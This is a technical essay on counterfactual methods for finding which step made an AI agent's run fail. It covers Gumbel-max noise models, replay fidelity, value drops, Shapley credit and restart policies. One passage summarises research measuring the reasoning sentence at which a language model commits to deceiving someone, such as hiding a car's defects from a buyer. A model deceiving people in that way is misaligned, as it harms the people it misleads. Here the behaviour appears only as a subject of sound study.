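The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens when someone changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a past case if something had been different). Forcing a different decision and continuing the run with new randomness belongs to the second level. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that interventions "only allow us to sample unrelated new observations".

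Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe Pearl's procedure for the third level. In the example with one shared server, it works like this:

1. Infer the hidden noise from what happened. The upload failed, so the server was down.
2. Change the action. The agent uses the command-line tool.
3. Predict the result with the same noise. The server is still down, so the upload fails.

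The procedure needs a structural causal model, which describes each event as a fixed function of its causes and random noise, so the noise is the only source of chance.

The first step often leaves some doubt. Suppose the website also fails one time in ten when the server is up, while the command-line tool always works when the server is up. The server is down 50% of the time, and the website fails another 5% of the time with the server up, so it fails 55% of the time overall. After a failed upload, the probability that the server was up is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. This is also the probability that the command-line tool would have saved the run.

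A counterfactual about a single run can therefore be a probability. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) examine a simulated case in which a clinician and an AI assistant failed to treat a patient with sepsis. They estimate an 82% probability that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment. They attribute a little under half of the override's effect to the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

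### Gumbel-max models

In the server example, it is obvious how the same noise would affect either action. It is less obvious when a chance event has many possible results, such as which document a search returns or which token a model writes next. Oberst and Sontag model such a choice by giving each option i its own random number g_i and picking the option with the largest total:

choice = the option i with the largest log p_i + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

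Here p_i is the option's probability and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers g_i follow a Gumbel distribution, so each option wins with exactly its probability p_i. For a counterfactual, the investigator keeps the g_i, changes the p_i and finds the new winner. If nobody recorded the g_i, the investigator can draw many sets of them and keep those that would have produced the observed choice.

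*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model wrote A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7 and the same noise is added to the new log-probabilities, the model is certain to write A again, because A's total has gone up and B's has gone down. A new draw would produce B 30% of the time. If the change had instead lowered A's probability to 0.3, the model would still have written A with the same noise with a probability of 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

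Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. Another option can replace the observed one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed option's.

### The answer depends on the noise model

Gumbel-max is only one way to turn random numbers into choices, and other ways can give different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag show this with four outcomes, which could be four documents that a search might return. In the run under study, the agent's query returned document 2. The investigator wants to know what another query would have returned:

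| Document | Probability with the original query | Probability with the new query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One simple noise model divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per document, each as long as that document's probability. The search returns the document whose segment contains a single random number. With the documents in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, document 2 covers 0.25 to 0.50 under the original query. Document 3 covers that range under the new query, so if the original search returned document 2, the new query with the same random number would certainly have returned document 3. If documents 3 and 4 swapped places on the line, it would certainly have returned document 4.

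Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use another model for dividing credit among an agent's actions. They reuse the observed result when the state and the action are the same as in the original run, and otherwise draw a new one. Here are the answers from all four models:

| Noise model | What the new query would have returned |
|---|---|
| Line, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | document 3 for certain |
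| Line, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | document 4 for certain |
| Gumbel-max | document 2 (77%) or document 4 (23%) |
| New draw for a changed action | document 2 (25%), document 3 (25%) or document 4 (50%) |

If only document 4 contains what the agent needed, the probability that the new query would have saved the run is 0%, 100%, 23% or 50%, depending on the model. All four models give the same probabilities for each query on its own, so no number of continuations could show which model is right.

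Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max partly because it excludes the first answer in the table. The new query makes document 3 less likely and leaves document 2 unchanged, so it would be strange for the new query to change the outcome from document 2 to document 3. Their preference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that data can't test it. Triantafyllou and colleagues' figure of 82% depends on a different untestable assumption.

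Li, Lee and Bareinboim point out that their assumption restricts only the causal model, not the decision process, but the counterfactual comes from the causal model. In the example with one shared server, their rule would give the command-line tool a 50% chance of rescuing the run unless the model included the server's state as a separate variable. An investigator who knows how the environment works should therefore include shared causes such as the server in the model, and use a general noise model only for the remaining chance.

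### From patients to tokens

Researchers first used Gumbel-max models in this way for decisions that nobody can repeat. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and asked how each would have fared under a new treatment policy. To imitate the gaps in real medical data, they hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. According to the model built from the remaining data, the new policy would probably have saved a group of patients who died, who made up 10% of all cases. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. New simulations confirmed that the policy was worse than the original one. The counterfactuals were wrong because the model of the environment was, but they helped the researchers find cases where the error was visible.

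In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for the best alternative sequence that changes at most k of the observed actions. They hold the noise fixed with a Gumbel-max model and work backwards from the end. For each state and number of changes left, they compare keeping the observed action with using one change to switch to the best other action. They tested the method on synthetic data and data from cognitive behavioral therapy. The method needs a small set of possible states, so it wouldn't work directly for an agent whose history is a long text.

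For language models, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token. In their illustration, a model says its favorite color is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If they replace "blue" with "purple" and draw new randomness, the model continues with "Thanks for asking." With the stored randomness, it continues with "It is the color of lavender." Reusing the same seed wouldn't be enough, because the second run starts partway through the answer, so its random numbers would be used for different tokens.

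Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from a finished text instead of storing it. They used this to see how an edited model would have written a given sentence, and found that edits to a model's treatment of gender also changed unrelated sentences. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing. It recovers the noise behind a text, changes the model's input and generates the text again. A setting controls how strongly the recovered noise affects the new text.

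These methods need access to the model's token probabilities and are harder to apply to a whole agent run than to a short answer. Chatzi and colleagues match the noise to positions in the text, so if a forced action is three tokens longer than the original, every later token receives noise that was originally used for a different token. The investigator could restart the position count at each step of the run, but that adds another choice about the noise model.

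### A fix for one run and a fix for similar runs

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for alternative actions that would have prevented an agent's failure, and evaluates them with chance both held fixed and drawn again. In one example, a plant dies in sunny weather, and the alternative is to give it more water at the first step. The first measure, validity, is whether the plant would have survived in the same sunny weather. The second, stochastic uncertainty, is the probability that the plant survives across all simulated weather, so a high value is good despite the name.

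They tested this on a simulated highway, where a trained driving agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. ACTER found a valid correction for 89% of the crashes. On average, these corrections avoided a crash in 85% of the simulated traffic conditions. Five simpler methods, which changed a single action, found fewer valid corrections, and theirs worked in 61% to 76% of conditions. So a correction that would certainly have prevented one crash could still fail in a quarter or more of similar situations. (These rates aren't Q values, because ACTER prescribes the last five actions instead of letting the agent continue by itself.)

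When people say that a decision caused a failure, they seem to be thinking of that particular run. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2022), in *That was close!*, showed participants a player who has ten time steps to reach a star by a red or a blue path. Most paths have a door that opens and closes at random. In three of the trials, the player takes the red path and loses because its door stays shut. The blue door also stays shut in the first of these trials, opens just in time in the second and opens early in the third.

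One group of 50 people judged beforehand whether the player would win on a given path. Another 50 saw the whole trial, including both doors, and judged whether the player would have won on the other path. A third group of 50 judged whether the player won or lost because of the path taken. Across the 18 trials, these causal judgments correlated at 0.96 with the judgments about what would have happened, but only at 0.21 with the judgments made beforehand.

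The figure is low partly because the people who judged beforehand gave similar, uncertain answers in nearly every trial. A simple rule based on the outcome and the final position of the doors also reached 0.90, so people may not have been imagining the other path in detail. Still, a reader who learns that step 12 caused a failure will probably take this as a claim about that run. An investigator who forced a different decision at step 12 and reran the rest with new randomness has evidence for a different claim, that the alternative usually works better from that point.

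### Sharing random numbers between two branches

Investigators can also share randomness without trying to reproduce the original run. They draw new random numbers for each pair of continuations and use them in both branches, once after the factual action and once after the forced one. The average difference stays the same, but the estimate can become more precise, because

Var(Y_forced − Y_factual) = Var(Y_forced) + Var(Y_factual) − 2 · Cov(Y_forced, Y_factual)

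where Y is the score of a continuation. The covariance is high when the same events help or harm both branches.

If both actions use the same server, the difference would have a standard error of 0.07 with 100 separate continuations for each action. If each pair of continuations shares random numbers, the server is up for both or down for both, so the difference is exactly zero in every pair. If the actions use separate servers, sharing random numbers does not help, because the two uploads depend on unrelated events.

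This still measures a tendency. To find out what would have happened in the original run, the investigator needs that run's own randomness.

### How exact the replay has to be

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators should report how well their replay works, and that the standard depends on the question:

| Question | Randomness after the changed step | What the replay has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
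| What tends to happen from here? | new for every continuation | the same distribution of results |
| What would have happened in this run? | the same as in the original run | every step of the original run, if nothing is changed |

For the first question, a restored run may differ from the original as long as it succeeds, fails and meets problems at the same rates. The investigator can test this by comparing many continuations from the restored state with many from the original state. For the second question, the restored run must match the original exactly. If a tool that worked in the original run fails when the investigator restores the run and changes nothing, any apparent effect of a forced action could be due to the tool.

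The saved states in their own experiment, described earlier, would have failed both standards. The restored copies departed from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower rate of tool failures and in 20 at the higher rate. Two unrelated sequences of tool failures would have differed in about 11 and 20 cases, so the copies reproduced the original run's tool failures little better than a new random draw would have.

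That would be acceptable for the first question if each copy drew its own random numbers. But all five copies of a state started with the same seed, so they amounted to one continuation repeated five times. An investigator who counted them as five independent samples would have been far too confident in the result.

The agreement between copies also made the replay look exact, so only a comparison with the live run revealed the problem. Restoring the position in the random number stream fixed it, as did rebuilding the state from the start with the original seed and the recorded actions.

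Even if the unchanged run replays exactly, "the same luck" can mean more than one thing after a change. In this environment, each tool call takes its random number from one shared stream. If the forced action needs one more call than the original, every later call takes a different number, and a failure may move from one tool to another. To keep an outage at the same time or on the same server, the investigator would have to tie the random numbers to the time or the server instead of to the order of the calls.

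### Sending the text back to the model

The language model is another source of differences. While it writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Investigators usually restore a history by sending the text to the model again, and the model recomputes these results. Rounding makes the new values slightly different from the old ones.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this matters for single tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems. Matteson chose tokens where the model's top two candidates had similar probabilities, forced each candidate in turn, and ran several continuations from each. The difference in success rate was taken as the token's effect. Matteson made each measurement three times with the same seeds, resuming from the model's stored results the first two times and sending the text again the third time.

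The table shows how often the second and third measurements differed from the first on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero. It leaves out tokens where all the measurements were zero.

| Model | Continuations per candidate | Text sent again | Stored results used again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
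| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with fixed rounding | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Even two identical batches of requests disagreed on 9% to 23% of the tokens. Sending the text again added 14 to 28 percentage points to that disagreement. This increase is partly due to which tokens were counted, since sending the text again can produce an effect where the first measurement found none. When Matteson counted only tokens with an effect in the first measurement, the increase was 7 to 21 points.

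The last row shows results from software that rounds the same way however the server groups requests. With this software, all three measurements agreed on all 395 tokens tested, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences.

These results are less worrying for estimates of V and Q than they look. Most of the disagreements were between zero and a small effect, and few effects changed from positive to negative. Resending the text shifted the measured effect by only −0.011 on average (95% interval −0.029 to 0.006). A tiny rounding difference can change one token, after which the continuation diverges even with the same seed. Resending the text probably works much like drawing new randomness, and the remedy is to run more continuations.

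Chance matters more when an investigator uses a few continuations to select important tokens. Matteson selected all tokens with an effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four continuations, 68% of the tokens selected in either the first or third measurement were selected in both, compared with 84% for the first and second. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 34% and 63%. An investigator can easily check for this by running the same measurement twice and reporting how often the results differ.

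The experiment covers only close decisions in one kind of task, so the rates for ordinary tokens are probably lower. Matteson never compared two measurements made by sending the text again, so it's unclear how much such measurements vary. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's stored results, but recommends the rounding fix, which others developed, as the first choice.

An investigator who can reach the model only through a company's servers can't use either remedy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model the same requests again with the same seed, and none of four answers matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. Four answers are very few, but if they are typical, an investigator can't hold a hosted model's randomness fixed. They can still hold the environment's randomness fixed by repeating the same outages and tool failures while resampling the model's decisions.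 In the server example, this would show that the agent couldn't have uploaded the report in that run, whichever tool it chose.

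## Which step committed the agent to failure

Even with accurate values of V and Q for every step, an investigator still needs a rule for choosing which step to blame. Researchers use several rules, and any of the three steps in the refund run can count as the one that committed the agent to failure, depending on the rule.

### The earliest step whose correction flips the outcome

AgenTracer and other methods attribute a failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This rule comes from Who&When, a dataset of failures in multi-agent systems that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025.

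The definition keeps the steps before the correction and has the later ones "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If nothing can go wrong after the correction, correcting any mistake saves the run as long as a correct path remains, so the step identified is usually the first mistake. *ReCast* also identifies the earliest step whose correction saves the run, but it lets the system continue by itself after the correction. If the system then makes another mistake and fails, a later step is identified instead.

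In the refund run, the agent does well after the best alternative at any step:

| Step | Factual action | Success after a factual re-run | Best alternative | Success after forcing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up the order | 0.064 | read the refund rules | 0.90 |
| 2 | decide to refund | 0.02 | escalate | 0.90 |
| 3 | issue the refund | 0 | abort | 1.00 |

Every step looks responsible, so the rule selects step 1, the earliest. A person reading the transcript would probably pick step 2, because step 1 is an order lookup, which isn't a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues consider only mistakes.

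Three experts labeled 184 failures for Who&When by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When they checked each other's uncertain labels, they disagreed on 9% to 50% of them, then settled on an answer together.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this disagreement is reasonable. Three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 failed runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code first, so they blame different steps. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them instead of requiring a single answer.

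Another rule selects the first failure from which the agent does not recover. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 170 failed runs, some of them from Who&When. Who&When attributes one of these failures to a step from which the lead agent recovered by giving the job to a different agent. *AGENTRX* instead labels a later step, where an agent invented a file path and the run did not recover. However, annotators see only one continuation of each step, and an agent that didn't recover in that continuation might have recovered in another.

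### The largest value drop

Shen and colleagues measure the agent's chance of recovering instead of judging it. They define the decisive step as the one with the largest value drop, V(h_(k-1)) − V(h_k). In the refund run, the drops are:

| Step | V before | V after | Value drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, look up the order | 0.231 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 72% |
| 2, decide to refund | 0.064 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 19% |
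| 3, issue the refund | 0.02 | 0 | 0.020 | 9% |

The drops add up to V(h_0), the agent's chance of success at the start, so this rule never counts the same loss twice. The harmless greeting, which had a resampling effect of 0.231, gets a drop of zero because V is 0.231 both before and after it.

The lookup at step 1 does no harm by itself, but it is decisive here because this agent nearly always decides to refund afterwards. If the agent escalated 95% of the time after a lookup instead of 5%, V(h_0) would be 0.865 and V(h_1) would be 0.856. The lookup would then lower V by only 0.009, and in a run where the agent decided to refund anyway, that decision would lower it by 0.836. A large drop at one step can therefore come from a poor choice the agent usually makes at a later step, so an investigator who wants to improve the agent should check what it usually does after the drop.

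### The last step at which the run could still succeed

Shah uses the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still detectably changes the outcome. Choosing the latest step avoids blaming an early one, such as the greeting, because some continuations also succeed when a later step is resampled. The point of no return is the earliest step after which V stays below a small threshold.

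These two rules are nearly the same. In a failed run, the effect of resampling step k equals V(h_(k-1)). Suppose that c is the smallest effect the investigator can detect and also the threshold for the point of no return. Then

point of commitment = the last k with V(h_(k-1)) > c

point of no return = the first k with V(h_k), V(h_(k+1)), … all ≤ c

If step k is the last one that starts above c, then h_k and every later history must be at or below c, so both rules name step k. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a third version for written reasoning. It names the first step where the model's highest value at that step or any later one is at or below a threshold, which is also the point of no return.

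The rules differ in practice because the investigator chooses the threshold for the point of no return, while the number of continuations determines which effects are detectable. Shah computes a bootstrap interval for each effect and counts the effect only if the interval excludes zero. A 95% interval excludes zero only if at least four continuations succeed. With only three successes, about 4% to 5% of the bootstrap samples would contain no successes, more than the 2.5% the interval leaves out at its lower end.

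The step that Shah's rule identifies therefore depends on how many continuations the investigator runs. The table uses the expected number of successes, rounded to whole numbers. Its last column shows the point of no return under Shen and colleagues' criterion, which requires a one-sided 95% Wilson limit on V of at most 0.15.

| Continuations per step | Successes when resampling steps 1, 2 and 3 | Point of commitment | Certified point of no return |
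|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5, 1, 0 | step 1 | step 2 |
| 60 | 14, 4, 1 | step 2 | step 1 |
| 200 | 46, 13, 4 | step 3 | step 1 |

Twenty continuations are too few to detect a 6.4% chance of success after the lookup or to rule it out, so the point of commitment comes early and the certified point of no return comes late. With more continuations, smaller chances become detectable, and the point of commitment moves later, towards the last step that has any effect. The certified point of no return moves earlier and settles at the step where V actually falls below 0.15.

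Counts in individual experiments vary around these expected counts, so with 60 continuations per step, Shah's rule would select step 2 only about 52% of the time and step 1 about 44% of the time.

With 200 continuations, resampling identifies the step that issued the refund as the one that committed the agent to failure, although Shah calls blaming that step "a category error" because the agent had already made its decision. Shah's test could not reveal this problem because it used an artificial three-step model in which the middle step settled the outcome, so resampling the last step had no effect however many continuations there were. Real agents often still have a small chance of changing their decision, so resampling a late step can change the outcome.

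A fixed threshold avoids the dependence on sample size, but the investigator has to justify the number. In the refund run, the true point of no return is step 1 with a threshold of 0.15, step 2 with 0.05 and step 3 with 0.01.

Running only a few continuations from each point can also make a run look lost too soon. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers restored the simulator at several points in each failed run and ran four continuations from each. They then identified the earliest tested point after which the measured success rate stayed at or below 0.1, which with four continuations means no successes. If the true chance of success is 30%, all four continuations fail 24% of the time. However, the test also requires that no continuation succeed from any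 later tested point, which makes it less likely to mark a run as lost too soon.

That study also excluded points of no return after step 420 of 520, because from there the robot can fail just by running out of steps. The original runs used greedy decoding, so the researchers switched to random sampling to get different continuations. The results therefore describe the sampled policy's chances of success, which may differ from those of the robot that failed.

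### Two steps that cause a failure together

Sometimes a run fails only because two things went wrong. Suppose a coding agent might forget to back up a file at step 1 and might overwrite it at step 2. The two errors are independent, each with a probability of 0.3, and the run fails only if the agent makes both. In the run under study, the agent made both.

Before step 1, the agent's chance of success was 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. Resampling step 1 redraws both decisions, so its effect is also 0.91. Resampling step 2 leaves the backup missing. The agent then succeeds only if it doesn't overwrite the file, so the effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the agent's initial 0.91 chance of success.

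The value drops add up to 0.91, but they are 0.21 for step 1 and 0.70 for step 2. The second error gets most of the blame only because it came second.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence on order. The investigator starts with both steps resampled, then fixes them one at a time to what the agent actually did. A step's contribution is the rise in the probability of failure when the investigator fixes it:

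| Order of fixing | Contribution of step 1 | Contribution of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The first row contains the value drops. A value drop is a step's contribution when the investigator fixes the steps in the order they happened, while the Shapley value averages the step's contribution over all possible orders.

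Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on an artificial model with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two causes and about zero for the third step, with a total of 0.909. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a language-model agent, because Shah validated it only on artificial models.

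The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of steps, so Shah samples some of them at random, pairing each with its reverse. The software also runs new continuations whenever a combination of fixed steps comes up again. Reusing old results would take less compute, but it would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

Triantafyllou and colleagues, who divide an effect among agents instead of steps, cite a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions. Two of these conditions require that the shares add up to the whole effect and that equal contributors get equal shares. The even split between the two coding errors follows from the equal-shares condition. Someone who thinks the agent should have been more careful once the backup was missing could reasonably blame the second error more.

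Shapley values can also give odd results for an agent's run. To calculate them for the refund run, the investigator must sometimes fix a later step while resampling the earlier ones. If the agent escalates the case but the investigator has fixed step 3, the refund goes out anyway. Suppose also that an agent forced to decide on a refund goes on to issue it 98% of the time, even if it has read the rules. The results are then:

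| Step | Value drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, look up the order | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 2, decide to refund | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| 3, issue the refund | 0.020 | 0.098 |

The order is reversed. Issuing the refund gets the largest share because it causes failure whatever came before it. But an agent that has just escalated a case would almost never issue the refund itself, so much of this share comes from sequences of actions the agent would rarely produce.

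A different problem arises when either of two errors is enough to cause the failure. Correcting one leaves the other in place, so tests of single corrections find no cause at all. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, studied this with simulated agents that handle payment problems. An agent may close a case because a message confirming the payment never arrived, for instance, and the customer then pays without receiving the goods. Sharma planted known faults in the delivery of such messages, along with harmless ones as distractions, and compared several ways of finding the cause:

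| What caused the loss | Cases | Changing only the agent's actions | Repairing one message at a time | Smallest set of repairs that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message fault | 169 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, both necessary | 126 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, either sufficient | 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The agent's own decision | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages show how often each method ranked a true cause first. Shapley values also identified it in every case. The agents were fixed programs, so one replay was enough to measure each repair exactly. A language-model agent would make the search much noisier. For any agent, though, a method that changes only the agent's actions can attribute the failure only to one of those actions, even when a lost message caused it, as the third column shows.

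### Sudden and gradual failures in coding runs

Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of value drops so far. Their main study used 15,576 continuations to examine 47 failed runs by a coding agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B. They repeated the study with a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, using 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations. All runs came from tasks that the agent solved two to six times in eight attempts.

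The search starts with eight continuations from each of several widely spaced points. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between neighboring points, it tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half with the larger fall, and so on, narrowing the drop to a single step if possible. It then increases the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32. Certifying a point of no return takes 24 continuations, nearly always with no successes.

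Random error would make a flat series of success rates look like many small rises and falls, so Shen and colleagues fit a curve that can only stay level or fall before measuring the drops. In simulations, this raised the share of failures they correctly classified as sudden or gradual from 49% to 92%. However, the curve cannot show recoveries. In one run, two of eight continuations succeeded from step 60 and all eight from step 70, but the fitted curve shows no rise.

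They call a failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The refund run would be a cliff, since 72% of its loss comes at step 1. Most of the failures were erosion. Of the 47 failed coding runs, 30 were erosion and 17 were cliffs, and the weaker agent had 40 erosions and 20 cliffs.

One of the cliffs occurred in a run on a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After the agent had confirmed the bug and read the relevant code, nine of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the cause must be in a different part of the library and ran a harmless search for it. None of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. In a run that eroded, on a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, the agent adopted a wrong explanation and pursued it for some twenty steps, while its chance of success gradually fell from about 75% to nearly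 zero.

The decisive step usually came early, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. About 81% of the decisive steps only read something, but so did 75% of all steps, so reading was not especially risky. Shen and colleagues conclude from the four runs they describe in detail that the agent usually loses its chance of success when it adopts a wrong explanation.

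Reasoning also commits language models to an answer suddenly in some cases and gradually in others. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence that commits a model to deceiving someone, for example by hiding a car's defects from a buyer. To find it, they sampled 50 continuations from each of about 14 or 15 points in every piece of reasoning and checked whether any sentence raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. The share of deceptive answers with such a sentence ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

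People could often recognize these sentences. When Merrill and Srivastava asked readers to mark the first sentence that made the decision clear, readers answered about a third of the time that none did. When readers did choose a sentence, the majority choice matched the measured one 96.8% of the time. A model that writes down its decision to deceive is probably much easier to catch than a coding agent that gets the wrong idea during a routine search.

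### Judges' labels against measured drops

The four judge models labelled a first mistake in 162 of their 188 readings of these runs and found none in the other 26. Sixty-seven of the labels fell before the decisive step, seven fell on it or within the short range of steps that contained it, and 45 fell after it but no later than the point of no return. The other 43 fell after the point of no return, when the run was almost certain to fail.

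In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong explanation in full, and OpenAI o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. By then the agent had lost nearly all its chance of success. A human annotator who read 30 of the failed runs did only slightly better than the judges. Of the annotator's 23 labels, two marked the decisive step and ten marked steps after the point of no return.

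The direct tests showed no fall in the success rate at most of the 95 labelled steps, and a fall of 0.2 or more at only four. Some tests used as few as 16 continuations on each side, so they can miss small drops. If the true chance of success falls from 0.30 to 0.20, a test of that size will show no fall about a third of the time. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the judges rarely find the steps that most reduce the agent's chance of success.

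The judges were also answering a different question, because their instructions asked for the earliest action that was wrong given what the agent knew and that contributed to the failure. An agent can make a real mistake that doesn't hurt its chances of success because it would probably correct the mistake later, and a reasonable action can make failure more likely. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A step that one of these judges labels may therefore have had little to do with the failure.

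### From the decisive step to the point of no return

The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step. The gap was two steps for cliffs and 13 for erosion, and in 11 runs both were the same step. So the agent often still had some chance of success after its largest loss, especially when it was losing value gradually.

In four of the 47 runs, the largest drop came after the point of no return. Two of these began with so little chance of success that the point of no return was the start of the task, so it makes little sense to call any step in them decisive. In a third, the estimates conflict. The largest drop, about 0.21, comes at step 98, but Shen and colleagues certify that V was at most 0.15 from step 76 on. Their certificate is probably wrong, because they begin their search at the first point without a success and don't test every later point as thoroughly.

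The number of remaining steps also affects the results. The agent had 100 steps per task, and 31% of its continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage on ten runs, giving the agent a fresh 100 steps at every point, the largest drop moved later in four of them. For the weaker agent, 58% of continuations ran out of steps, and the drop moved later in all ten runs tested. A late drop in these runs may mean only that the agent had too few steps left to finish.

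### Restarting a run

If the measurements are useful, they should help someone decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run with the remaining steps would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They estimated what would happen if the agent restarted there or at other points:

| When the agent restarts | Success on the failed runs | Success on all runs of these tasks |
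|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| Restart point | 29% | 57% |
| Decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| Point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| Step chosen by GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 40% |
| Step chosen by GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 37% |
| Step chosen by GPT-5.5 | 16% | 36% |
| Step chosen by OpenAI o3 | 12% | 41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% | 37% |

In the last column, the three measured points clearly beat the judges. But Shen and colleagues have measurements only for failed runs, so they assume that a policy based on these points would never restart a run that was going to succeed. The judges are scored without this assumption, and they lose many successes by restarting good runs. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the steps chosen by the two GPT-6 judges worked slightly better than restarting at the measured restart point, and restarting at step 10 worked better still. The 13-point gain therefore depends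 on knowing which runs to leave alone, which the study did not test.

Shen and colleagues also actually restarted the agent, eight times for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, against a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of these cases, the restart point was the beginning of the task, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, and the two rates were nearly equal at 26% and 27%. In the other 17 cases, the new runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with about 25% for continuing. Restarting can therefore help a lot when a run has gone badly.

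### How reliably the decisive step can be found

Shen and colleagues tested how often their method finds the right step by treating each fitted curve as the truth, simulating new continuations from it and repeating the search 20 times. Excluding the tests of the judges' labels, the full procedure used about 276 continuations per run. It found the exact step in 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. It was exact 39% of the time for cliffs and 22% for erosion.

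Leaving out the final confirmation roughly halved the number of continuations, to 147, but reduced exact recovery to 16%. Using fewer starting points took 230 continuations and was just as accurate as the full procedure. Most of the difficulty comes from comparing similar drops. Even with 32 continuations on each side, a drop of 0.10 at one step can easily appear larger than a drop of 0.15 at another.

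Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more reliable because it rests on a confidence limit rather than a comparison between drops. That seems right for most runs, despite the conflicting case above. For a run that eroded gradually, an investigator would do better to report the range of steps where most of the loss occurred, or the whole curve, than to name one step.

### Minimal failing prefixes

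*Before the Fall* allows for failures that have no responsible step. Its comparison of later points with the start is called Δ-Minimal Failing Prefixes, where a prefix is the beginning of a run up to some step. In terms of V, the comparison measures how much of its original chance the agent has lost so far:

V(h_0) − V(h_k)

The total loss after step k is the sum of all the value drops up to that step, so several small losses can add up. In the refund run, the total loss is 0.167 after step 1, 0.211 after step 2 and 0.231 after step 3. The answer depends on the threshold, as it does for the point of no return. If the investigator requires a loss of at least 0.15, the shortest prefix that qualifies ends at step 1, and if they require at least 0.20, it ends at step 2.

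The researchers tested agents based on the older models Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 on tasks involving calendars, orders, email and inventories. They sorted the failures into three groups:

| Failures | Became likely during the run | Already likely at the start | Unstable when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 natural failures | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 runs with a planted fault | 7 | 20 | 23 |

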